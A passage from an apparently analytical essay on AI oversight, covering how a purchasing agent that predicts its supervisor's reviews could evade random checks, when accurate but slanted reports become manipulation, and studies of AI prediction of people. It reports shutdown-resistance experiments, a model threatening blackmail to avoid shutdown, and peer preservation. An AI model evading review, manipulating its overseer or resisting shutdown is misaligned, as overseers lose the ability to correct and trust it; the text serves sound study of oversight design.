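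Now suppose the agent can also forecast the draws. It is right with probability $q$, whether or not a review is coming, and it misbehaves only when it forecasts no review. For each order, it gets away with misconduct with probability $(1-p)q$, and she catches it with probability $p(1-q)$. To deter it, she needs $4p(1-q)$ to be at least $(1-p)q$, which means

$$p \geq \frac{q}{q + 4(1-q)}$$

| Accuracy of the forecast of each draw | Share of orders she must review |
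|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

If she kept reviewing 20% of orders while the agent forecast her draws with 90% accuracy, it would misbehave in 74 orders out of 100, and she would catch it in two of them. A heavier penalty helps if the forecast is imperfect. If the agent's penalty for being stopped were 40 instead of 4, she would need to review 18% of orders when its forecasts were 90% accurate and 71% when they were 99% accurate. If the forecasts were perfect, she would still have to review every order.

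Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, study a similar problem in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. One player commits to a probability for each possible move. The opponent knows these probabilities and also gets a noisy view of the actual move. Athanasakos and Perlaza prove that the first player's average result lies between what it would get if the opponent knew only the probabilities and what it would get if the opponent saw the move itself. In one of their examples, the first player loses about 0.2 in the first case and 2 in the second. In another, the opponent's view makes no difference because the first player's best plan is to make the same move every time. A supervisor who reviews every order is in the same position, because the agent has no random choice to predict.

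If she reviews orders at random, the agent can't predict when she will look, but it may still predict what she will notice. If a review catches misconduct only half the time, she has to review 40% of orders instead of 20%, even if the agent can't predict which ones she will pick. If a review catches it less than 20% of the time, reviewing every order isn't enough. Misconduct that she notices but lets pass has the same effect as misconduct she misses. An agent that predicts her well can look for misconduct that she would miss, and it writes the order summaries she reads. Random reviews would therefore have to be more thorough than her usual check and give her access to the original documents.

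### Where an unforeseen choice could come from

The simplest source of unpredictability is a physical device. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, suggested a quantum randomizer, whose output nobody can predict even in principle if the view of quantum theory he favored is right. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, noted that such a device can make a person as unpredictable as anything else, but no more so. That is unpredictable enough for choosing which orders to review. The agent is more likely to read the result, for example in a log it can open, than to predict it. The device should therefore be out of the agent's reach, and the draw should come after the agent can no longer change the order.

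People are worse at randomizing without a device. Scriven thought it was comparatively easy to invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel, but gave no data. Psychologists usually find that people asked to make up random sequences switch too often and avoid long runs. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs built simple machines that played matching pennies against people. By looking for patterns in the previous few rounds, the machines won more often than they would have by chance.

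A weak pattern of this kind may be manageable. If it let the agent forecast the supervisor's draws with 60% accuracy, she would have to review 27% of orders instead of 20%. But an agent with years of records can use more than her last few choices, including the fact that she reads less closely on Friday afternoons.

She can also rely on information the agent lacks, such as the leaking warehouse roof that made its forecast wrong. She could deliberately gather more, perhaps by asking the warehouse manager for reports the agent doesn't see. Unlike randomness, this would improve her decisions as well as make them harder to predict. But each halt reveals some of what she knows to the agent, so a confidential list of suspect suppliers won't stay secret for long if she keeps using it unchanged.

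Scriven advises anyone who secretly gains the ability to predict an opponent to save that ability for a very large gain, because using it will prompt the opponent to change tactics. An agent that had learned to predict the supervisor's draws might therefore behave perfectly on ordinary orders, and her records would then look the same as if random review were working.

Adding reviewers helps only if the agent makes different mistakes about each of them. Suppose any of three reviewers can halt an order, and the agent forecasts each one's decision with 90% accuracy. It is right about all three 73% of the time if its errors are independent, but 90% of the time if the reviewers always decide alike.

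One reviewer's schedule can also reveal another's. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, analyze two guards protecting four targets from an attacker who can see whether the first target is guarded. If the attacker couldn't see this, the defender's best average result would be 0. Suppose the guards cover the first two targets together two-thirds of the time and the other two the rest of the time. The attacker can then work out where both guards are by looking at the first target, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. The defender's best average is −1/3, achieved by always guarding the first target, so that the attacker learns nothing by looking at it, and sending the second guard to one of the others at random. By analogy, if the agent can see one reviewer's calendar, that reviewer should follow a fixed routine, and the randomness should come from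 the others.

### Setting out to prove the forecast wrong

A person can also try to be unpredictable by working out the prediction and doing the opposite. Scriven argued that this makes some human choices impossible to predict, however much the predictor knows. He imagined a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that she would halt an order, she would realize this and let the order through. So if the information is true, it can't imply what she will do. Defiance would also be more effective than tossing a coin, since a predictor would still guess the toss correctly half the time.

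Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. To predict the chooser, the predictor has to work through her calculations, and she has to work through the predictor's to find out what it predicted. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish. If only the predictor finishes, it predicts her correctly, and if only she finishes, it has to guess. An AI system that can calculate much more than its overseer would presumably be the one to finish, so Scriven's argument gives little reason to think a human overseer could avoid being predicted.

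She doesn't need to calculate anything if the predictor tells her its prediction. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) base their version of this paradox on the case mentioned earlier, in which she always does the opposite of the prediction she is given. They point out that a simple computer program could do the same by printing 1 whenever it receives 0, and 0 whenever it receives 1.

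The predictor fails here because its announcement is one of the causes of her choice, even though it may be able to predict exactly how she will respond to either announcement. Philosophers disagree about what the paradox shows about laws of nature, and Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* argues that the existing solutions are inadequate. For the supervisor, it's enough that she can defy a forecast if she hears it in time.

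### Making the system disclose its forecast

Designers could require the agent to show the supervisor its forecast before she decides. She could then prove the forecast wrong, but this wouldn't necessarily give her more control over the agent. If she always did the opposite of what it announced, the agent could get any order approved by announcing that she would halt it. Any announcement would come true if she always went along with it, so the agent could announce whichever decision it preferred. Rummens and Cuypers call this disposition to go along a fatalist mechanism. A tired supervisor who trusts the agent might behave in nearly the same way.

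Most people's reactions fall between these extremes, and a forecaster can sometimes allow for them. Herbert Simon showed, in a result Scriven discusses, that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact vote forecast that comes true even though voters react to it. Suppose the agent announces that the supervisor will halt a share $x$ of next month's orders, and she reacts by halting a share $0.6 - 0.5x$. An announcement of 40% will then come true. Scriven objected that this can fail if people's reactions change abruptly at some forecast value. If the supervisor halted every order after an announcement below 50% and none otherwise, no announcement would come true.

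A disclosed forecast is more useful if it comes with reasons. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people can accept or reject a prediction about themselves depending on what else they learn. For example, people might reject a prediction if they learn that the predictor is using it to manipulate them, or that it rests on an urge they would rather not act on. If the agent tells the supervisor only that she will approve an order, she learns little about what to check. If it adds that she will approve because it's Friday and the summary leaves out the supplier's new bank details, she knows to check those details. But an agent that wants the order to go through has an incentive to withhold these reasons.

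Alternatively, the agent could seal its forecasts until after she has decided. It couldn't use them to steer her, and she could check afterward how predictable she had been. If the sealed forecasts of her draws were right 60% of the time, for example, she could raise her review rate to 27%. But a dishonest agent could seal worse forecasts than it had. If its true accuracy were 90%, she would need to review 69% of orders. She could have a separate system forecast her draws from the same records, which would show at least how predictable she is to that system.

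### What unpredictability costs

The main drawback of random reviews is the time they take. If each review takes one unit of the supervisor's time, reviewing 20% of orders takes 0.2 units per order on average, and reviewing 69% takes 0.69. She still judges each order on its merits, so a review only delays a good one.

Halting orders at random is much worse. In the off-switch example, a supervisor who made no mistakes got an average of 7 per order. If she also halted one order in ten at random, the average would fall to 6.3, and about 19% of the orders she halted would be good ones. A halt would then be weaker evidence that an order was bad, and a confident agent would have more reason to discount it. Adding reviewers can have a similar effect. If any one of three reviewers can halt an order, and each independently halts 10% of good orders by mistake, together they will halt 27% of the good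 orders.

Random leniency also weakens a commitment. In the case where the supervisor had to halt plan A more than 80% of the time to deter the agent, deciding by coin toss would give the agent reason to try it. She can combine commitment with randomness by announcing her review rate, keeping each draw hidden until the agent has submitted the order, and always stopping the misconduct she finds. She should also respond predictably to honest reports of mistakes, or the agent may have good reason not to report them.

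## When does influencing an overseer become manipulation?

The supervisor relies on the agent's reports for orders she doesn't review closely. Whatever the agent writes will affect her decision, and an agent that forecasts her decisions well can predict how. Designers can't forbid this influence without forbidding reports, so they need a way to tell which influence leaves her override meaningful.

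Suppose the agent wants to order from a supplier whose price is 8% below the usual one, and which delivered two of its last ten orders late. It has drafted two reports:

- The warning report: "Two of this supplier's last ten deliveries were late. Its price is 8% below our usual supplier's."
- The reassuring report: "This supplier's price is 8% below our usual supplier's. Eight of its last ten deliveries were on time."

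The warning report and the reassuring report are both accurate and contain the same facts. The agent forecasts a 90% chance that the overseer will halt the order after reading the warning report and a 10% chance after reading the reassuring one. It scores 10 if the order goes out and 0 if she halts it, so its expected score is 1 with the warning report and 9 with the reassuring one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people toward some goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument. It adds that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight. The reassuring report that the supervisor reads is hard to classify under this description, because she knows all the facts in it but probably doesn't know how much the wording affects her.

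### Whether the agent gains by changing her decision

One approach looks only at the agent's incentives. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if it can influence that variable and can use this influence to raise its score. Formally, there is such an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

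The right side is the score the agent expects from its best policy. The left side is the score it would expect if it followed that policy but $X$, here the supervisor's decision, took the value it would have had after some choice $d$. The agent's best policy is to send the reassuring report, which gives an expected score of 9. If it sent that report but she decided as though she had read the warning, the expected score would be 1. Because these scores differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on her decision.

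Designers can also check, without any numbers, whether an agent could have an incentive to influence its overseer. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's choice through that variable to the agent's score. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

An agent with good goals has this incentive too. Suppose the agent cares only about the company and sends the warning report because the order is bad. Its report affects her decision and her decision affects the company, so the diagram has the same chain of arrows. The test identifies agents that could gain by manipulating her, which includes every agent with a reason to tell her anything.

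A similar problem can arise with a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It might show people upsetting posts because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

### Rewarding only some of a report's effects

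*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this remedy. Designers mark part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. The agent is then rewarded only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part, just as causal indifference excluded effects that pass through the press of the button.

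To calculate the reward, designers first choose a default action, $\bar{a}$, such as submitting the order on the company's standard form. They then estimate what the supervisor would think of the order after the default. Finally, they score each action $a$ as if it had all its usual effects except that her opinion, $Z$, stayed as it would be after the default:

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}]$$

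Suppose she halts half of such orders when she sees them on the standard form. Both reports then score 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the agent no longer gains by reassuring her.

The agent doesn't gain by warning her either, so the method shares a weakness of indifference, which also gives an agent no reason to inform its overseer. If the reassuring report takes even slightly less effort, the agent will send it, and she will still approve the order with 90% probability.

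Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places, but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many directions. A supervisor's opinion of an order is probably much less stable if it is based on a single report.

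In the first of two simulations Farquhar and colleagues used to test the method, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person always stayed on the path, so it takes the long route. When the researchers gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident. It then took the short route, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A purchasing agent built this way wouldn't try to confuse the supervisor, but if she misread a report for some other reason, it would exploit her mistake.

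The second simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grew more interested in the topics the system showed them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

### What the agent is trying to do

The reassuring report has the same effect on the supervisor whether the agent sends it to save effort or to avoid a halt. People usually judge the two cases differently because only in the second is the agent trying to mislead her. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines this difference in terms of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

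*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a test. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

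The supervisor could test the purchasing agent this way by promising to approve the order whichever report it sends. If the agent is then equally willing to send the warning report, it had been reassuring her to get her approval. If it still prefers the reassuring report because that report is less work, approval wasn't its only reason and may not have been a reason at all. A fuller version of the definition covers agents with several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

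*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies a similar test to a whole policy. In its example, a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker strikes only if the defender retreats. The defender's best policy is never to retreat, because then it always looks strong. If the attacker were never going to strike, the defender would retreat when weak, which is the honest policy. Its reason for standing its ground is therefore to prevent an attack. A purchasing agent that sends a reassuring report about every order, good or bad, does much the same.

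An agent can intend to affect an overseer's decision without doing anything wrong. If it sends the warning report because it wants her to halt a bad order, it intends the halt by the same test. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same diagram condition as an instrumental control incentive, so the diagram alone can't distinguish this case from manipulation either. Also requiring the agent to intend to give her a false belief would pick out deception, but it might not cover the reassuring report. She could read that report, believe nothing false, and still approve an order she would have halted after the warning.

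Intentions are also hard to observe. Inferring them from behavior in this way works if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its situation, and adapts only when it gains by doing so. An agent that recognized the supervisor's promise as a test could keep sending the same report and appear to have had no interest in her approval. An agent that predicts her better seems more likely to recognize the test. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a system's intention from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, but notes that intention becomes more complicated when a system acts autonomously.

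Foreseeable effects may be the most useful of these for an agent that forecasts well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that doesn't require any intention. It starts from how much more likely the agent thought its action made the bad outcome, compared with an alternative. Suppose the order is a bad one. The agent expected it to go out with probability 0.9 after the reassuring report and 0.1 after the warning, a difference of 0.8. The definition then reduces this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

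$$0.8 \times \frac{N - c}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the extra cost of the alternative, and whoever applies the formula chooses $N$ to set how much cost counts as an excuse. If the warning report costs 1 more to write and $N$ is 10, the degree of blame is 0.72. An agent that didn't know how wording affects her would have expected the same result from both reports, so its degree of blame would be 0. On this account, a better forecast makes the agent more responsible for what it writes, even when it was only saving effort.

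### Whether she still halts what she should

Designers could ignore the agent's reasons and look only at the result, as Carey and Everitt do with their condition of vigilance. The condition is met if the supervisor still orders a stop whenever stopping is better given what she knows.

How we should judge the two reports then depends on how much a late delivery would cost. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 10 to the company and a late one costs it 20. With a 20% chance of lateness, the order is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so she is right to approve it, and the reassuring report has done no harm. If a late delivery would stop an assembly line and cost 60, the order is worth −4. She should then halt it, so the same report has led her to approve an order by mistake.

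If the agent left out the late deliveries, she would count as vigilant when she approved the order, as she did with the bland summaries earlier, provided the average order is worth approving. So when a late delivery would cost 60, the agent can meet this condition by hiding the late deliveries, though it would fail if it described them reassuringly. Designers could fix this by requiring that she know certain things, but they would have to decide which things.

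Vigilance also covers only decisions about whether to stop the system. Carey and Everitt point out that a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant overseer has no reason to stop it. The system could even manipulate her into being more vigilant. Carey and Everitt defined control by behavior and its consequences because people can test for these without access to the system's internal workings.

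The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, prohibiting certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A reassuring report about a supplier with a mixed record would be very unlikely to meet that threshold. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, note the Act's harm requirement in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* and argue that testers also need to look at the process of manipulation. Their reasons are that undermining people's reasoning is wrong even if they end up no worse off, and that a model's behavior is what testers can observe before release.

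### Whether the agent gives her reasons

Philosophers have tried to identify what is wrong with the process of manipulation itself. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) reviews the main proposals and finds counterexamples to most of them.

Manipulation need not be hidden, though perhaps the most influential account defines it as hidden influence. That account seems to fit a report worded to reassure a supervisor, who doesn't notice the wording's effect. But an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies is manipulating the buyers even if they know why he does it. Subscribers who give up on canceling a service because the process is so tiresome usually know what the company is doing, too. Defining manipulation as hidden also encourages people to make its targets responsible for spotting it.

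Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Critics object that charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without bypassing reason, and that people properly accept a great deal of testimony without thinking it through. The two reports raise a further difficulty, because if a change of wording moves the chance of a halt from 10% to 90%, the warning report, like the other one, presumably affects the overseer through something other than her reasoning.

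The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the intention to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This definition fits fraud well but misses manipulation that nobody intends. For example, a website owner might let software test many designs and keep whichever sells most. The winning design may well pressure or mislead customers, although the owner never meant to trick anyone. In much the same way, a purchasing agent whose training rewarded approvals could learn to write reassuring reports.

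Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem by looking at how the influencer chose its method. Influence is manipulative if the influencer aims to be effective but didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons. An agent that sends the reassuring report because it gets approvals is therefore manipulating her, even if the order is good and nobody designed the agent to do this. An agent rewarded for halts would also be manipulating her if it sent the warning report because it gets halts. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* suggests detecting this by comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons.

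Of these accounts, Klenk's seems the most useful for judging an override, because it explains how an accurate report can make a supervisor's approval uninformative. In the earlier example, 97% of the orders the supervisor let through were good, compared with 80% of all orders, because her decisions depended mostly on the orders themselves. If the agent can get any order approved by choosing which true statements to report, her decisions depend on the agent's goal instead, and the 97% falls to 80%.

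Klenk's account still needs a clearer description of what revealing reasons involves. Without one, everything a language model writes may count as manipulation, since the aim of revealing reasons may explain none of it. A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't solve the problem, because a sentence like "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation.

### What she would have decided otherwise

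All of these accounts compare what the supervisor decided with what she would or should have decided, but it isn't clear how to choose that baseline. No neutral wording would reveal her uninfluenced opinion. She might halt half of such orders after reading the standard form, 80% after an hour with the full file, and nearly all if she got no report.

The choice of baseline can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can also order from the usual supplier, which scores 6 and which the overseer always approves. If a path-specific objective uses the standard form as its default, the cheaper order scores 5, so the agent chooses the usual supplier. If designers instead use her opinions from the start of the year, when she halted only 30% of such orders, the cheaper order scores 7, so the agent proposes it.

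Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how people's opinions would develop if a trustworthy policy were in charge. If that is impossible, designers can assume a rule for how opinions usually change or, if they expect little change, hold opinions fixed at their starting point. For more than one step, designers can't determine the effects that the calculation needs from experiments alone, so they also need a good simulation or further assumptions about causes. It is hard to say what someone's opinions would have been without the agent if she has worked with it for years.

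A frozen baseline also treats learning as manipulation. If the supplier has since hired a better delivery firm and the agent explains this, the supervisor has good reason to change her mind, but the agent gets no credit for telling her.

The other accounts have baselines too. The test for intention compares the agent's report with some alternative, and Klenk's account compares it with the report that an agent trying to reveal reasons would have written. The vigilance account compares the overseer's decision with the right one given what she knows. Asking her afterward whether she felt manipulated wouldn't settle whether she was, because a system that influences people may also influence what they count as manipulation.

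### Measuring manipulation

Recent experiments also had to choose baselines. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. For others, the model also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent information. The rest read cards that favored one side. Afterward, participants stated their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

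In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did without those instructions. But the model changed people's beliefs at about the same rate with or without the instructions, and in both cases more often than the cards did. In finance, the manipulative instructions made the model better at strengthening people's existing views, but not significantly better at reversing the views of those who disagreed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups with more. Counting manipulative phrases in the purchasing agent's reports would therefore be a poor way to estimate their effect.

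The version instructed not to deceive more closely matches the purchasing agent, which has its own goal and sends only accurate reports. We can't tell how much of that version's influence was manipulation, because the study's measure of success includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health studies, which may partly explain why the model appeared least effective there.

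*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) compared types of manipulative wording in a smaller experiment, in which 120 participants each did twelve tasks. Its index of vulnerability, which combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, averaged 0.58 when the AI system appealed to expert authority and 0.22 when it used neutral wording. Emotional urgency, popularity and appeals to the common good fell in between. A week later, the measure of how much of the effect remained was 0.61 for authority and 0.32 for neutral wording. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the researchers devised the indices themselves and the paper gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

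Other studies measure separately whether people notice manipulation and how they respond to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that records how often people flag a manipulative message and how often they choose the option it steers them toward. The difference matters for the hidden-influence account because a supervisor might notice the reassuring wording and approve the order anyway. One experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes closer to an override, since it concerns what a companion app does when the user tries to leave. In it, 1,137 people saw either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, such as a hint that they would miss out on something. They then said how manipulative the reply seemed and whether it would make them want to stop using the app.

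The supervisor could run a similar experiment herself. After the agent settled on each order, a coin flip would decide whether it reached her on the standard form or with a report in the agent's own words. Suppose she halts 26 orders in 100 on the standard form, 18 of them bad and 8 good, but only 18 in 100 with the agent's reports. If those 18 are all bad, the agent has helped her avoid halting 8 good orders. If 10 are bad and 8 are good, it has talked her into approving 8 bad orders that she would otherwise have halted. To tell which had happened, she would need to find out how the approved orders turned out, which could take years for some of them.

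## How well AI systems predict people, and what they do when told to stop

The examples so far have assumed that the purchasing agent can predict its supervisor as well as each example requires. In tests from 2025 and 2026, real systems predicted people much less accurately. In other experiments from the same period, language models received instructions to stop partway through a task. Most models usually complied, though how often depended heavily on the wording and on whether they could check who was asking.

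### People on average and one at a time

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known attempt to predict human choices with a language model. Researchers trained an existing model further on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

Centaur's results on one of these experiments, the two-step task, show that predicting a population is different from predicting a person. In this task, a first choice leads to a second, which may bring a reward. Some people plan ahead, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, notes that Centaur reproduces the mix of the two strategies across participants. But its average negative log-likelihood, which measures how little probability a model gave to what people did, is 0.51. This corresponds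 to a typical probability of $e^{-0.51} \approx 0.60$ for the option a person chose, compared with 0.50 for guessing between two options. Part of the shortfall is probably due to randomness in people's choices, which no model could predict.

Another critique, *Not Even Wrong* (2025), objects that Centaur models behavior but not cognition and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a much weaker one to its use as a forecaster. The purchasing agent can predict the supervisor's halts without an account of how she thinks, at least until she meets a kind of order that isn't in its records.

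In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models given a particular person's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had each already answered over 500 questions, and compared people's answers with those of their twins on 164 outcomes. Accuracy measures how close the two answers are on the question's scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

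| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the twins' improvement over random answers came from information about how people in general respond. Their estimates of a group's average answer were about as accurate as a survey of ten people. They may be less reliable at predicting the results of experiments, since in an earlier study that Peng and colleagues describe, twins reproduced only about half of the effects researchers had found in people.

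Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results with 500 members of a long-running German household survey. Their best versions reached an accuracy of 0.788 and a correlation of 0.59 on 183 held-back questions. One likely reason is that these questions came from the same survey as the answers given to the models, while Peng and colleagues used new studies. The purchasing agent's task is more like the German one, since the agent predicts more decisions of a kind already in its data.

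Kinzinger and Hartmann summarize a study in which an AI model predicted the answers of 1,052 Americans to a standard social survey, using a transcript of a two-hour interview with each person. Because people don't always answer the same way twice, the model's accuracy was compared with how well participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The model was 83% as accurate as the participants with the interviews, and 74% as accurate with only demographic facts.

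The low correlations that Peng and colleagues found are less reassuring for an overseer than they look, because they measure how well a model can tell which people will give higher answers than others to the same question. The purchasing agent has only one supervisor and has to predict which orders she will halt. If she halts the orders that most supervisors would, the agent could predict her decisions well without knowing anything that sets her apart.

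*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that information about a participant didn't improve predictions of that individual in psychology experiments. It also found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, makes models match human behavior less well. So the agents that companies deploy may predict people less accurately than the raw models they started from, unless developers also train them on human decisions, as Centaur's developers did.

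### Forecasting when someone will step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests a forecast very close to the purchasing agent's. Twenty people each worked through 20 tasks with an agent that browsed the web for them, and they could pause it or take over at any time. The researchers then had several models predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set.

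| Forecaster | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions foreseen (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "no intervention" | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 59 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on 1,247 other steps | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures and F1 scores that Guo and colleagues report (F1 combines misses and false alarms). The three commercial models were right less often than a rule that always predicts no intervention. The specially trained model was only as accurate as that rule, although half of its predictions of intervention were correct.

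A system trying to avoid interventions would gain little from forecasts like these. When the trained model predicted no intervention, the user still stepped in about 12% of the time, compared with 15% for a random step. Better prediction is probably possible now, because the commercial models were older and had no special training, and the trained model had far less data on any one person than an agent would have from years of a single supervisor's decisions.

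Guo and colleagues also grouped the users by how they intervened. They left one group, which they called hands-off, out of the test because these users never intervened in the data, so there was nothing to predict. Always predicting no intervention would have been correct for this group. An agent can likewise predict that a supervisor who has stopped checking its work won't intervene, without a model of that person.

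In the robot study that found people tend to step in after progress has stalled, eight people supervised a simulated robot. The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that tends to step in when recent progress is poor, and used it to rank six methods of training the robot. *Q-OIL* reports that this ranking exactly matched the one from tests with real people. This result is about people on average, so it doesn't show how well the simulated supervisor would predict when a particular person will next take over.

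Predicting what an overseer will say is harder than predicting whether she will step in. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) simulated software developers using 89 recorded sessions with coding agents. An AI judge scored the simulated replies 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and 45 when the simulator had to write three replies in a row. Sixteen developers read replies simulated from their own sessions and marked 49% as "Sounds like me" and 38% as "Partly".

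In about 6% of replays, the simulator let the agent continue at least once when the real developer had stepped in, while in 52% it generated requests for work the developer had never wanted. An agent that relied on it would probably be too cautious more often than too bold.

Guo and colleagues also built a forecast into a working agent, which asks for input only when it predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier agent. The comparison is rough, because 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier agent. The ratings also don't measure how many mistakes went uncaught when the agent didn't ask, and in the offline test the forecasters missed most interventions.

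### Stops that interrupt a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the most detailed of the early shutdown experiments in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of math problems and a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

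Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

A rival explanation is that the models received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Thorstad cites a test by a Google DeepMind team in which three models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions also explained how to shut down. They complied even when the researchers told them a more capable system would replace them.

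This is good evidence against a drive to survive, at least in that setting, but weaker evidence against the incentive argument, which requires only a task and a halt that interferes with it. The purchasing agent in the first example split its order to protect its score, with no drive to survive. The experiments suggest that in current models a clear instruction can usually take priority over the task, but whoever writes the instruction still has to foresee the conflict.

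Thorstad adds that the task was harmless and that the problem was largely with Grok 4, so the results for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance. That reading fits the runs where researchers told the models to comply. Without that instruction, two of the other twelve resisted nearly as often as Grok 4 or more often.

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Of the cases here, this one is the closest to evading an override, because the model tried to change the supervisor's decision before anyone told it to stop. But the emails revealed the planned shutdown, so the experiment didn't test whether Claude could have predicted it from the supervisor's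 ordinary behavior.

Models may also act to keep other models running. University of California researchers studied this behavior and call it peer preservation (Fortune, 2026). They suggest that models may be copying patterns in human data or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### Stop requests at arbitrary points

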